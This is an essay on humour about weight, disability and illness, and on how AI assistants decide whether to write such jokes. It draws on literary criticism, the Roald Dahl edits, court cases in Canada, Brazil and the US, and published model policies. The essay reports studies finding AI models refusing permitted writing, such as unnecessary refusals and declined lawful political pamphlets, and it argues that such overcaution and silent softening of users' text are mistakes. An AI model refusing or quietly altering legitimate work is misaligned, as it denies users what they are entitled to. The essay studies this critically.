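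Moderate moralism seems the most plausible of the three for comic writing, because noticing the cruelty clearly ruins some cruel jokes but not others. But an assistant can't use any of these positions to decide when to refuse. Gaut doesn't claim that bad art corrupts people, and a chant can be catchy, well rhymed and vicious. The dispute is more useful for editing. An assistant helping a modern Montagu could tell her that the insult about the oyster knife is better than the one about Pope's back, because it is about something he did.

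### Disability as a plot device

Some of the most influential criticism of writing about disability concerns stories that contain no insults. In *Narrative Prosthesis*, Mitchell and Snyder (2000) start from the paradox that disabled people are everywhere in literature, from one-eyed Odin to Captain Ahab, yet readers rarely connect these characters with one another or with the lives of actual disabled people. Critics of how literature treats race or sex, by contrast, have often complained that certain people are missing from it.

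Mitchell and Snyder argue that stories need something to have gone wrong, and that disability is a convenient choice. In their account, a story first shows a difference, then creates a need to explain it, and then moves it to the centre. Finally, the story repairs the difference by curing the character, rescuing them from contempt, killing them, or presenting another way of living as valuable. The title compares the story to an artificial limb, made to compensate for something missing.

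Their example is Hans Christian Andersen's *The Steadfast Tin Soldier*. A boy gets 25 tin soldiers, one of whom has one leg. The 24 perfect soldiers stay in the box because there is nothing to tell about them. The one-legged soldier falls from a window, sails down a gutter in a paper boat and passes through a fish, and his missing leg never gives him trouble. It matters again only near the end, when he returns to the paper dancer he loves, who he thinks also has one leg. Then a boy throws him in the fire. The missing leg starts the plot and marks him for destruction, but almost none of the story is about living with one leg.

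Adams (2024), in *Disability and the Novel*, quotes the two critics' larger claim that disability is the "master trope of human disqualification", a standard way of marking someone as less than a full person. A novel with a disabled character also usually has only one, so readers see that character as remarkable and not as a member of a group that other people treat badly.

A seminar call from the American Comparative Literature Association (ACLA) asks whether the theory holds for all narratives. It cites Sami Schalk, who argues that Black women's speculative fiction uses disability as a metaphor while also attending to it as a material fact. Another problem is that Mitchell and Snyder count coming to value a different way of living as one kind of repair, so their four steps describe good books about disability as well as bad ones. A writer can use the steps to see what purpose a disability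 serves in a story, but not to establish that the use is wrong.

An assistant might add a fat customer to a canteen sketch without being asked, partly because a comic character needs to stand out quickly and weight is an easy way to do that. The assistant could check whether its draft mentions the customer's size again after using it to make him recognizable. If not, it could give him another distinctive feature, such as an odd hat.

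### Illness as an insult

Sontag (1978) argues in *Illness as Metaphor* that illness is not a metaphor, and that the healthiest way to be ill is to resist thinking of it as one. She says people invent fantasies about a disease while its cause is mysterious and its treatment poor. In the nineteenth century, people thought tuberculosis made its victims soulful. In the 1970s, they thought cancer was shameful, so relatives shunned patients and the largest American cancer hospital mailed its bills in envelopes that didn't identify the sender.

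The last part of Sontag's book is about politics. Machiavelli compared disorder to consumption to recommend early treatment, but modern writers prefer diseases they think incurable. The Nazis called Jews a cancer, Trotsky used the word for Stalinism, and Nixon's lawyer John Dean used it for Watergate. Sontag admits to having once called the white race the cancer of human history. She argues that the comparison makes a problem seem wholly evil and justifies violence against it, since a cancer has to be cut out. It is also hard on people with cancer, who keep hearing their illness used as a name for the worst evils.

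A review in NYU's *Illness as Metaphor* entry argues that Sontag never shows that the metaphors harm patients, and that thinking about one's own illness without metaphor is probably neither desirable nor possible. The first criticism is partly fair. Sontag documents shame and secrecy, but fear of dying could have caused both without metaphor. Later experiments give her claim a little support. In 2015 David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit habits that raise their risk of it. Sontag partly conceded the second criticism in 1989, when she wrote that nobody can think without metaphors but that some are worth retiring.

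Sontag's argument against illness as metaphor is much stronger against a columnist who calls immigration a tumour than against a patient whose ward poem calls the drip stand a bad dance partner. The patient is using a metaphor to describe an illness, while the columnist is using an illness to condemn something else.

### Poets on their own bodies

Some of the best poems about bodies mention a trait bluntly, so bluntness alone isn't the problem. The American poet Lucille Clifton begins *homage to my hips*, reprinted in 1987, with "these hips are big hips". The hips don't fit into "little / petty places", have never been enslaved, and can spin a man like a top. Clifton uses "big" as praise, and if anything in the poem is ridiculous, it is the places her hips don't fit.

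In *Critique of My Thighs*, Malik (2025) answers Clifton with a poem whose speaker makes herself small in a lift and wishes she could have written an homage instead of a lament. An assistant that treated the poem as a cry for help would misread it. The speaker is ashamed of her thighs, but she also calls her hips heirlooms and her body a temple, and she remembers a dying grandmother who was skin and bones. The poem shows more value in her body than she can see. Shen describes a kind of unreliable narrator who is sincere but mistaken in running himself down, and readers tend to feel closer to such a narrator.

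The 2011 anthology *Beauty Is a Verb* collects work by disabled American poets. According to the National Book Critics Circle, it favours writing that rejects both pity and the "supercrip", the disabled hero who overcomes impossible odds. In the Poetry Foundation's *Disability Poetics*, its editors later recalled a time when people in the arts would not discuss disability at all. This is consistent with Mitchell and Snyder's finding that disabled characters are everywhere, because people who were not disabled invented nearly all of those characters.

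In the preface to *Beauty Is a Verb*, excerpted on Jacket2, Jennifer Bartlett traces the book to a 2005 reading in New York. The poet Norma Cole, who had lost her speech after a stroke and then regained it, read a poem there built from a list of words she could no longer say. Jim Ferris's comic poem "Poems with Disabilities" makes fun of how people talk about access, in the voice of someone guarding a reserved space as if a page of poetry were a car park. Long River Review's *Poetry a Way of Being in a World Not Made for Us* quotes Vassar Miller, who had cerebral palsy, as writing that "No man's sickness has a synonym", and Sontag might have agreed.

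A user who asks for a poem in this style may well want the word "crippled" or "fat" in the first line. Removing it would produce the sentimental verse these poets were trying to get away from.

### Taking "fat" out of Roald Dahl

In February 2023 the Daily Telegraph reported that new British editions of Roald Dahl's children's books contained hundreds of changes and no longer used the word "fat". Augustus Gloop, the greedy boy in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, was now "enormous" instead of "enormously fat". The publisher, Puffin, and the Roald Dahl Story Company had begun reviewing the books in 2020 with Inclusive Minds, an organization that works on inclusion in children's books. The company said that it wanted all children to be able to keep enjoying the stories, that publishers often review the language when reprinting old books, and that the changes were small and carefully considered.

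Salman Rushdie called the edits "absurd censorship". Suzanne Nossel, who ran the writers' group PEN America, warned that readers would lose the chance to see books as their authors wrote them. Dahl, who died in 1990, could not agree to the changes. Philip Pullman suggested letting the books go out of print and reading better ones. Within a week of the Telegraph's report, Puffin announced that it would also publish 17 of the titles with their original texts, so that families could choose.

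The different kinds of edit didn't all fail in the same way. Changing "fat" to "enormous" did very little, because the stereotype is in the plot. Augustus is still a huge boy who can't stop eating, and he still falls into a river of chocolate because of it. A fat child whose class has just read the book may be called Augustus Gloop for the rest of the year, whichever edition the class used.

In *James and the Giant Peach*, the editors replaced a couplet describing Aunt Sponge as "terrifically fat" and flabby. In the new one, she is a "nasty old brute" who deserves to be squashed by the fruit. Gaut's theory might favour this change, because Aunt Sponge is cruel to James and the new couplet condemns her for that. But it is mostly a judgement of her, so it gives children less to picture than Dahl's description did. It is also harsher, because Dahl didn't say in his couplet that she deserved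 to be squashed.

The witches in *The Witches* are bald under their wigs. The editors added a sentence to tell readers that women may wear wigs for many other reasons and that there is nothing wrong with that. A child whose mother is having chemotherapy might be glad of the addition, but it also interrupts a grandmother who is trying to frighten her grandson.

An assistant that silently changes "fat" to "large" in a user's limerick softens the text much as Puffin's editors softened the description of Augustus Gloop. The assistant has less excuse because the user, unlike Roald Dahl, is alive and can be asked. Puffin's eventual solution was close to disclosure, since readers can buy either version and know which one they are getting.

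### Four questions for judging a piece

Swift, Montagu and the Dahl edits suggest four questions that an assistant could ask about a piece before writing it. What does it ridicule? Would it work without the trait? Does its form signal irony? Could somebody take a passage out of it and use it as abuse? The table applies these questions to two of the works above, the clinic sketch, Clifton's poem and an invented request for a verse that calls a lying minister demented.

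| Piece | What it ridicules | Works without the trait? | Signals irony? | Passage usable as abuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A Modest Proposal* | Landlords and heartless planners | No, it needs the poor | Yes | Yes |
| Montagu's verses | Pope, partly through his back | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Clinic sketch | The seller and his trade | No, he needs customers | Only if the writer adds signs | Yes |
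| *homage to my hips* | Petty places, if anything | No | No, and it needn't | Hardly |
| Verse about the minister | The minister, through dementia | Yes | No | Yes |

For the clinic sketch, the answers are mostly advice on how to write it. The assistant should make the seller the narrator and the customers cleverer than he thinks. One might ask what happens when she stops the injections, and he might change the subject. To reduce the harm if a line is quoted out of context, the assistant can also put the seller's motive in the same sentence as his contempt, as Swift does with the landlords. The seller might say, "They've no willpower, thank God, or I'd still be selling conservatories," which shows his greed even when quoted alone.

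Some readers will misread a work however well it is written. Shen quotes the critic Ansgar Nünning's remark that a pederast would find nothing wrong with the narrator of *Lolita*. Someone who already despises fat people may enjoy the seller's remarks and miss the point of the sketch. That can't be a reason to refuse to write it, because the same reason would rule out satire about any prejudice that people still hold.

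The question about removing the trait is useful only when the answer is "yes", which means that the trait is decoration and the writer could drop it. A "no" is uninformative, since Clifton's poem needs her hips just as the classroom rhyme needs the stammer. For the question about stray passages, a "yes" is the uninformative answer, because almost any good satire contains a line that would be vile by itself. It is better treated as a warning that the piece might be quoted out of context than as grounds for refusing. Neither question is much use for the ward poem, which may ridicule nothing.

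The verse about the minister shows that the first question is not enough. A politician's lying is a fair target for satire, and the minister has more power than the person mocking him. But the insult depends on dementia being shameful, so it also demeans people who have nothing to do with him, much as Montagu's line does. The assistant therefore has to ask what the piece uses as an insult, as well as whom it attacks. The decision is easy here because the verse is also bad satire, since dementia would excuse the minister's false statements when in fact he remembers the truth. The assistant can suggest a verse about a man with an excellent memory for everything except his promises, and explain why it is stronger satire.

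If the user still wants "demented", there is little reason to refuse. People use the word loosely all the time, and one more use in a poem about a minister adds little harm. But if the user wants eight verses about dribbling and incontinence, the minister has become an excuse for mocking people with dementia.

The questions stop helping when the politician may really be ill. Suppose a user wants a sketch about an ageing president who loses his train of thought in meetings while his aides tell the press that he is sharper than ever. The subject is important, and the sketch has to show the symptoms. The aides are the obvious target, but the biggest laugh will probably come when the president greets the same ambassador three times, and part of that laugh is at a confused old man. One writer would cut that scene. Another would keep it because the aides' lie has to look ridiculous before anyone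 will be angry about it, and an assistant could reasonably write either version.

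## Free expression and a private company's assistant

The classic arguments for free expression mostly concern governments, so they may not apply to a company. If a democratic government banned a sketch about an ageing president, the writer could challenge the ban in court. A writer whose assistant declines to write the same sketch usually has no legal claim, but can write it without help or try another assistant.

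### Autonomy, received opinion and distrust

The argument from autonomy starts from the idea that adults are entitled to decide for themselves what to believe. In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a state takes this decision away from people if it suppresses a text because the text might persuade them. He concluded that a state may not ban a text just to keep readers from forming bad opinions or acting on them. Writers have a similar claim to decide what they say.

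If an assistant declines to write a limerick, the user can still write and recite one, so the refusal doesn't suppress their speech. The free-expression argument against refusals is stronger for people who can't easily write alone. Someone whose cerebral palsy makes typing slow, or who has lost words after a stroke, may depend on an assistant for anything longer than a few lines, so a refusal comes closer to silencing them. Users' autonomy is also a good reason not to soften a piece secretly, because they can't decide what to do about a change they don't know of.

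In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society loses something whenever it silences an opinion. Nobody is infallible, so an opinion that most people reject may be right, or partly right. Even when the accepted opinion is right, people who never hear it challenged end up repeating it without understanding it. Mill feared public disapproval as well as the law, so his argument applies to more than governments. But it protects only writing that expresses an opinion others can test. The ward poem could challenge the belief that patients ought to be brave, and the clinic sketch attacks a trade, but the classroom rhyme is only about how a boy talks.

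The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer set out the argument from distrust in 1982. His argument was roughly that the line between harmful and harmless speech is hard to draw and officials draw it badly, partly because they want to protect themselves from criticism, so it is safer to deny them the power to ban speech, even if some of what they would ban really is harmful. This argument doesn't depend on the writing having any value.

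Companies also have their own interests, such as avoiding embarrassing screenshots, lawsuits and quarrels with governments, and these are a poor guide to whether a joke hurts anyone. A company that mainly feared bad publicity would be strict about jokes on traits with organized defenders and lax about the rest. The argument from distrust therefore applies to companies better than the arguments from autonomy and received opinion do. It is less urgent for companies than for governments, though, because a company can't imprison anyone and its customers can leave.

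### A few assistants and very many writers

Switching to another assistant only helps if it will write what the first one refused. When one publisher rejects a book of fat jokes, another may take it. But a handful of companies supply most of the assistants people use and train them on much the same text, so those assistants may refuse the same requests.

Suppose a writer can try *n* assistants, and each refuses a share *r* of requests. If their refusals are unrelated, the share that every one of them refuses is

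$$P(\text{all refuse}) = r^n$$

If five assistants each refuse half of all requests, independently of one another, all five will refuse the same request about 3% of the time. If they all refuse the same half, that rises to 50%, and trying a sixth assistant that refuses the same half won't help. The shared refusals then work like a law, although no legislature has passed one. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this general problem "outcome homogenization", with decisions such as hiring in mind.

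Kim and colleagues' results fall between the two extremes, because Grok readily wrote the fat jokes that the other four models often refused. A determined writer could get a fat joke, and one with some technical skill could run an open-weight model at home. But most people probably use whichever assistant comes with their phone or word processor, and give up after a refusal or two.

### Declining to compose

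A company can reply that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to write something. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of a Belfast bakery whose Christian owners had refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The judges held that the owners objected to the message, not the customer, and would have refused the same cake to anyone. A company that won't write rhymes about stammering for anybody can make a similar argument. The argument is weaker if its model's answer depends on who is asking, and Kim and colleagues found that naming a speaker often changed the answer.

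Writing something for a person also differs from hosting what they have written. When Facebook removes a post, it takes down something a person has already said to an audience. When an assistant declines a request, the person loses only the time spent asking. A comedian who wants help with her own draft about the way she walks falls between these two cases. The words and the opinion are already hers, so the company has much less reason to object to them.

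The comparison with the bakery has two weaknesses. The owners had decided what they believed, whereas a model's refusal may not reflect anyone's decision or conscience. And guests at a birthday party who hear a limerick will attribute it to the person reading it, not to OpenAI. American courts haven't settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that its chatbots' output was speech.

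Still, a company is entitled to choose its products whether or not it has a conscience. The free-expression arguments give users grounds to criticize a refusal and ask for reasons, but rarely a right to the text they requested.

### Mike Ward and Jérémy Gabriel

None of the court cases closest to this subject involves an AI. They concern comedians, and what the state may do to them.

Between 2010 and 2013 the Quebec comedian Mike Ward performed a show that mocked local celebrities he thought people were afraid to laugh at. One was Jérémy Gabriel, a teenage singer with Treacher Collins syndrome, which affects the face and often the hearing. Ward called him ugly and joked about drowning him. According to The Advocate, a Canadian legal magazine, over 100,000 people saw the show across about 230 performances, and some 7,500 DVDs were sold. Gabriel, who was 13 when the show began, said that other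 pupils repeated the jokes and that he had suicidal thoughts. In 2016 Quebec's human rights tribunal awarded him 35,000 Canadian dollars.

In October 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada overturned the award by five votes to four. The court's *Case in Brief* (2021) explains that the majority relied on the tribunal's own finding that Ward had chosen Gabriel because he was famous. Fame is not a prohibited ground of discrimination in the Quebec Charter, so the tribunal had no authority to hear the case. The majority also set a test for such cases, under which a reasonable person would have to see the comments as inciting others to detest or vilify the target's humanity, and as likely to lead to discriminatory treatment. It found that Ward's jokes met neither condition and said they "exploited, rightly or wrongly, a feeling of discomfort in order to entertain".

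The four dissenting judges thought the jokes were plainly about disability, since they made fun of Gabriel's mouth and his hearing device. In their view, Ward's reason for choosing him didn't change that. They saw the case as being about a disabled child's right not to be publicly humiliated. They argued that since nobody would tolerate conduct that degraded such a child, words with the same effect shouldn't be tolerated either.

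The legal scholar Leonid Sirota was relieved by the result. His blog post *It Ends Well* (Double Aspect, 2021) treats it as rejecting, by a narrow margin, any right not to be offended. His later piece, *We were a vote away from devastating our free-speech rights*, attacks the dissent.

The dissent's question, what Ward used against Gabriel, is more useful to an assistant than the majority's question of why he picked him, because people can choose a target for any reason and still make the joke about a disability. The majority's test also covers only how third parties might treat the target, not the target's own distress. That may be right for a discrimination tribunal, since Canadians can sue for defamation elsewhere, but it would be a bad test for the classroom rhyme, whose whole purpose is to distress the pupil. The majority did call making fun of a disabled young person's appearance repugnant,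 but held that a joke is not discriminatory just because it is repugnant.

### A conviction and an acquittal in Brazil

The Brazilian cases also involve weight and illness. In June 2025 a federal court in São Paulo sentenced the comedian Léo Lins to eight years and three months in prison for a show he performed in 2022. According to Brazil Reports' *Brazilian comedian sentenced to jail for racist, homophobic jokes* (2025), about 4,000 people saw it live in Curitiba, and the recording spread quickly on YouTube. Chortle's *8 YEARS* (2025) lists obese people, people with HIV and disabled people among the many groups he mocked, and reports the court's view that his work spread verbal violence and intolerance. The newspaper Repórter Diário gives the offences as racism and ableism, neither of which obviously covers weight.

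A federal appeals court acquitted Lins in February 2026, ruling that he lacked the specific intent the offences require. That test would be hard for an assistant to apply, because most users who ask for a joke don't state their intent.

In 2023, a state court had already ordered Lins to remove the same show from YouTube. Capelotti (2024) traces the dispute in *Leo Lins’ stand-up comedy routines* up to the Supreme Court, where a justice lifted the order.

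In a separate civil case, the town of Novo Hamburgo sought 500,000 reais from Lins over another show, whose jokes it called racist, ableist and fatphobic. Repórter Diário reports that the judge rejected the claim because the town had quoted jokes, often out of context, without showing that they had harmed anyone. The judge added that people who buy a ticket for Lins know what sort of humour to expect, and that people who dislike it can stay away but can't impose their sensitivity on everyone else. The same reasoning applies to a user who asks an assistant for a joke, but not to the person the joke is about, who may not have chosen to be involved.

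Weight was central to a case against another Brazilian comedian, the television presenter Danilo Gentili. In August 2026 the Superior Court of Justice let stand a ruling against him over posts about Sâmia Bomfim, a member of Congress. *A decisão do STJ sobre condenação de Danilo Gentili por ataques* (Moura, 2026) describes the comments as fatphobic. He has to pay 20,000 reais and delete the posts from X, according to RedeTV!'s *STJ nega recurso de Danilo Gentili e mantém condenação por ofensas* (2026). Bomfim holds public office, so comedians can fairly mock her votes and speeches, but her weight is as irrelevant to those as dementia is to a minister's lies.

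Ward mocked a named boy and won, so the three cases do not establish a rule that comedians may mock groups but not named individuals, although Lins and Gentili fit it. The cases were also decided under different laws.

An assistant's maker has more in common with SBT, the Brazilian television network that dismissed Lins in 2022 after he joked about a child with hydrocephalus. SBT didn't have to prove intent or discrimination, and Lins went on performing elsewhere. If every network, theatre and website had dropped him on the same day, that would have looked much more like a ban.

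### A burning cross and a list of traits

*R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) is the American case most relevant to rules that list specific traits. In 1990 several teenagers burned a cross in the yard of a black family in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender". All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the ordinance was unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why.

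Minnesota's courts had read the ordinance as covering only "fighting words", insults likely to provoke immediate violence, which American governments may ban. Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that a government still can't ban fighting words only on certain topics. St. Paul allowed them about someone's politics, union membership or homosexuality. Scalia also thought the ordinance favoured one side of some arguments, because a protester could use fighting words against anti-Catholic bigots but not against Catholics.

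Byron White and three other justices would have struck the ordinance down because it also covered speech that was merely offensive, but White rejected Scalia's reasoning. He argued that if a city may ban all fighting words, it may also ban only the kinds it considers most harmful, and that forbidding it to choose among them would only encourage it to ban more speech.

The First Amendment binds governments, not companies, so a company may keep a list of protected traits that St. Paul could not. OpenAI's hate rule is still awkward in the way Scalia described, because it names disability but not weight. Scalia would favour a rule against abuse that names no traits, while White would let the company start with the traits of the people who suffer most.

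White's argument is stronger than Scalia's when applied to comic writing about bodies. Scalia worried about the state taking sides in a debate, and disputes about religion do have sides. There is hardly any debate between people who stammer and people who speak fluently, so a rule that protects people who stammer doesn't silence an opposing side. Weight is more complicated because people do argue about dieting, drugs and health. A rule against insulting fat people could make an assistant too cautious to write for one side of that argument.

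### What OpenAI promises and what Anthropic leaves open

In its February 2025 update to the Model Spec, OpenAI committed itself to intellectual freedom, including the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion". The exception is significant harm to the user or others, such as terrorism. OpenAI also intended that version of the Spec to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. By that standard, refusing to write a birthday limerick is a mistake if no rule in the Spec explains the refusal, and the user could object on that basis.

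The principle protects comic writers less than it seems to. It covers discussion, and a model could discuss fat jokes without writing one. It is also hard to reconcile with the hate rule, which forbids insults about disability whether or not they do significant harm. Much satire uses insults to convey ideas, so OpenAI couldn't settle the matter by saying that an insult isn't an idea.

OpenAI has also begun to ask outsiders what the limits should be, which partly answers the argument from distrust. By early 2025, about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in its pilot studies. OpenAI said the studies had influenced some changes but did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

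Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. Mor, Abend and two colleagues, all scholars of law or computer science, assess it in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They praise Anthropic for publishing so much of its reasoning, but regret that the term "human rights" never appears. The previous constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think sources like the Declaration would have given the document an internationally legitimate foundation and a common language for the many countries where people use Claude.

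Mor and colleagues also compare rules with standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Rules have much the same strengths and weaknesses as closed lists of traits. Standards can handle unforeseen cases, but the person applying them may be biased. In a legal system, rules give more power to legislators and standards give more to judges. Mor and colleagues point out that with an AI model, one private company holds both kinds of power, because its staff write the policy and its product applies it. A judge also normally explains how a standard led to a decision, whereas a model's explanation of its own answer may be unreliable.

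They nonetheless prefer standards for Claude, because a language model weighs context however its makers word the policy. They cite Meta as a warning. Over the past decade it has written longer and more detailed hate-speech rules while handing enforcement to language models that don't apply them like rules. Users who read the detailed text may expect more precision than the system has. If this argument is right, adding more traits to a company's list may help a fat user less than the list suggests.

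Mor and colleagues don't discuss humour or stigmatized traits. International law protects expression "in the form of art", and lets states restrict it when the restriction is set out in a clear law and is necessary to protect other people's rights. A company could usefully borrow those conditions by asking whether a published rule covers the refusal and whether something short of refusing would do. But human-rights language alone wouldn't settle the hard cases about humour or stigmatized traits, since all nine judges in *Ward* applied a human rights charter and still split five to four.

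### Chatbot tests on political speech

Free-speech organizations have tested what assistants will write, mostly about politics. In February 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, published a study in which Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama sent six chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects. The chatbots refused more than 40% of them. All six refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports, while most would write one in favour. A 2025 edition, *That Violates My Policies*, also compared AI laws in several countries and found that models had become more willing to answer.

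The lopsided result on sports is the kind of bias Mill argued against, because users could get help with only one side of an unsettled dispute. But both posts state opinions about a policy, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would refuse a limerick about someone's weight. A model that had come to refuse fewer requests about politics might not have come to refuse fewer about disability.

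A newer study found that one country's restrictions on speech seem to affect what AI models write for users elsewhere. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models in English as if from Australia. It made seven kinds of request for political criticism, including pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticize the authorities in places such as Japan, Chile and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, such as Thailand, China and Saudi Arabia. Claude, for example, wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined one against the king of Thailand, although an Australian may lawfully publish any of these at home.

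The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause of the bias. Models may have absorbed it from their training data, which would contain fewer attacks on a king whose subjects go to prison for making them, or companies may have weighed their own legal risks. Either explanation should worry people who distrust companies to decide what assistants will write, since foreign governments would be partly shaping those decisions.

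The study included limericks, but only about governments and leaders, so it provides no direct evidence on humour about weight, disability or illness. However, laws on mocking those traits differ between countries. Brazilian prosecutors took Lins to court for jokes that an American comedian could tell without fear of prosecution. Researchers could test for a similar effect by asking AI assistants for the same joke about a deaf man in São Paulo and a deaf man in Chicago, in both English and Portuguese.

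## Whether a policy can be consistent

An assistant that joked about a deaf man in Chicago but refused the same joke about a deaf man in São Paulo would look inconsistent. Its maker could reply that it had followed one principle in both cities, which was to obey local law. The critic and the company could both be right, because people mean at least four things by "consistent":

- The same request always gets the same answer (repeat consistency).
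- Changing only the trait or group in a request never changes the answer (swap consistency).
- The same reasons decide every request, although the answers may differ (consistency of reasons).
- A company's models, filters and apps all give the same answer (product consistency).

An assistant would satisfy all four if it refused every joke or if it wrote every joke, including the classroom rhyme, so a company can't aim for consistency alone.

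Swap consistency can also conflict with consistency of reasons. Suppose two people each ask for a birthday limerick about their own weight. One says they are fat and the other says they have anorexia. The assistant should write the first limerick and keep weight out of the second. It would fail a swap test, even though it decided both requests by considering what the verse could do to the person who asked.

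Consistency of reasons is the easiest kind to fake, because a company can nearly always think of a reason after its assistant has answered or refused. It is meaningful only if the company states its reasons in advance and other people can use them to predict how the assistant will respond to new requests.

### Asking twice, or asking another product

Models generate text partly at random, so a model can write a limerick in response to a request and later refuse the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of requests got mixed answers over five tries. Larsen attributes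 this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to errors by the model that labelled the answers. Larger commercial models may be more consistent.

The answers varied most when it was unclear whether a request was harmful. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen didn't put jokes about weight or disability in a separate category. People disagree about whether such jokes are harmful, so answers to requests for them may well vary more like the answers to the copyright requests, though this is a guess.

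Inconsistent refusals also protect people less than the refusal rate suggests. If an assistant refuses the classroom rhyme 80% of the time, independently on each try, a bully who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it (1 − 0.8⁵). An honest user may give up after one refusal.

Models from the same company can disagree too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, and compared the answers of 12 models. One request is for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson. A writer who wants the clinic sketch to end with the seller richer than ever is making a similar request.

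The researchers collected over 26,000 requests on which five OpenAI models differed sharply, although OpenAI's Model Spec applied to all five. They also collected over 9,000 on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed sharply, and many of those disagreements revealed unnecessary refusals. The requests were meant to be difficult, so these numbers don't show how often the models disagree in ordinary use.

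Filters add another source of inconsistency. OpenAI notes that its Spec describes only the model, while the whole product also includes memory, custom instructions and monitoring. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that most of them did not reliably detect hate against disabled people. A company's model could therefore refuse the classroom rhyme even though its filter would let it through.

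A homework app for ten-year-olds and a roast-comedy app should answer the birthday limerick request differently because their users differ. A difference between the large and small versions of one model is harder to defend, since a user who picks the cheaper one hasn't asked for a different policy on jokes.

### Two traits and a thousand requests about each

Swap consistency runs into an arithmetic problem when requests for jokes about one trait are hostile more often than requests for jokes about another. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 joke requests about trait A and 1,000 about trait B. In 100 of the requests about A and 400 of those about B, the request is hostile, meaning that the user wants to hurt someone. The assistant sees only the wording, which is harsh in 80% of hostile requests and 10% of harmless ones for both traits. Some of the harmless users who use harsh wording want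 a savage limerick about themselves.

| Requests | Trait A | Trait B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile, harsh wording | 80 | 320 |
| Harmless, harsh wording | 90 | 60 |
| Hostile, mild wording | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless, mild wording | 810 | 540 |

Harsh requests about A are hostile 47% of the time (80 of 170), and those about B are hostile 84% of the time (320 of 380). If the assistant refuses whenever hostility is more likely than not, it will write every joke about A and refuse every harsh one about B. Two users whose requests differ only in the trait will get different answers. The assistant will also refuse harmless users who have trait B and want harsh jokes about themselves, because so many other people want to mock them.

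The assistant could instead refuse all harsh wording. It would then pass a swap test, and it would refuse 10% of harmless requests and 80% of hostile ones about either trait. But it would refuse 17% of all requests about A and 38% of those about B. Harmless requests would make up 53% of the refusals about A and 16% of those about B.

Forcing the two refusal rates to match would not help either. To refuse 38% of requests about A, the assistant would have to turn down 210 more, all mildly worded and about 205 of them harmless. To refuse only 17% of requests about B, it would have to fulfil 210 harshly worded requests that it now refuses, about 177 of them hostile.

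The conflict comes from the share of hostile requests. Call that share *h*, and let *t* and *f* be the chances that a hostile and a harmless request use harsh wording. If the assistant refuses all harsh wording, then

$$\text{refusal rate} = ht + (1-h)f$$

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{harsh}) = \frac{ht}{ht + (1-h)f}$$

Both quantities depend on *h*, so they differ between the traits even though *t* and *f* are the same. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues published more general results, prompted by a dispute over the risk scores that American courts use for defendants. Roughly, when a behaviour is more common in one group than another, an imperfect prediction can't have the same error rates for both groups and also mean the same thing for both.

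Equal refusal rates are the worst of these goals for comic writing, because they lead to harmless users being refused over other people's motives. Treating identical wording alike is a better goal, and here it adds few mistakes. Refusing all harsh wording produces 250 mistakes in 2,000 requests, counting both hostile requests granted and harmless ones refused. Refusing only when hostility is more likely than not produces 240. Refusing all harsh wording stops 80 more hostile jokes about A and blocks 90 more harmless ones, so it is preferable if a hostile joke does slightly more damage than a mistaken refusal.

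The conflict would ease if the assistant had better evidence than wording. Suppose it also considers whether the joke is aimed at someone who hasn't agreed to it, and the combined signal flags 95% of hostile requests and only 1% of harmless ones. Then 91% of flagged requests would be hostile for A and 98% for B, so the assistant could treat the signal the same way in both cases and refuse. The refusal rates would still be about 10% for A and 39% for B, but that gap would mostly reflect what users wanted.

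Nobody seems to have published how often requests for jokes about weight, disability or illness are hostile, so the rates for any real pair of traits are unknown.

### When a swap should change the answer

Some researchers think treating every group alike is the wrong goal even when motives are the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups the same. They argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups.

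One of their questions describes two people arriving at a lawyer's office, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair. Someone asks which of them could not understand the discussion. The model has to choose the more harmful assumption, and the expected answer is that it was the man in the wheelchair, because this matches a stereotype. An assistant that wrote a joke about each man's confusion would pass a swap test, but only the joke about the man in the wheelchair would repeat something that disabled people often hear.

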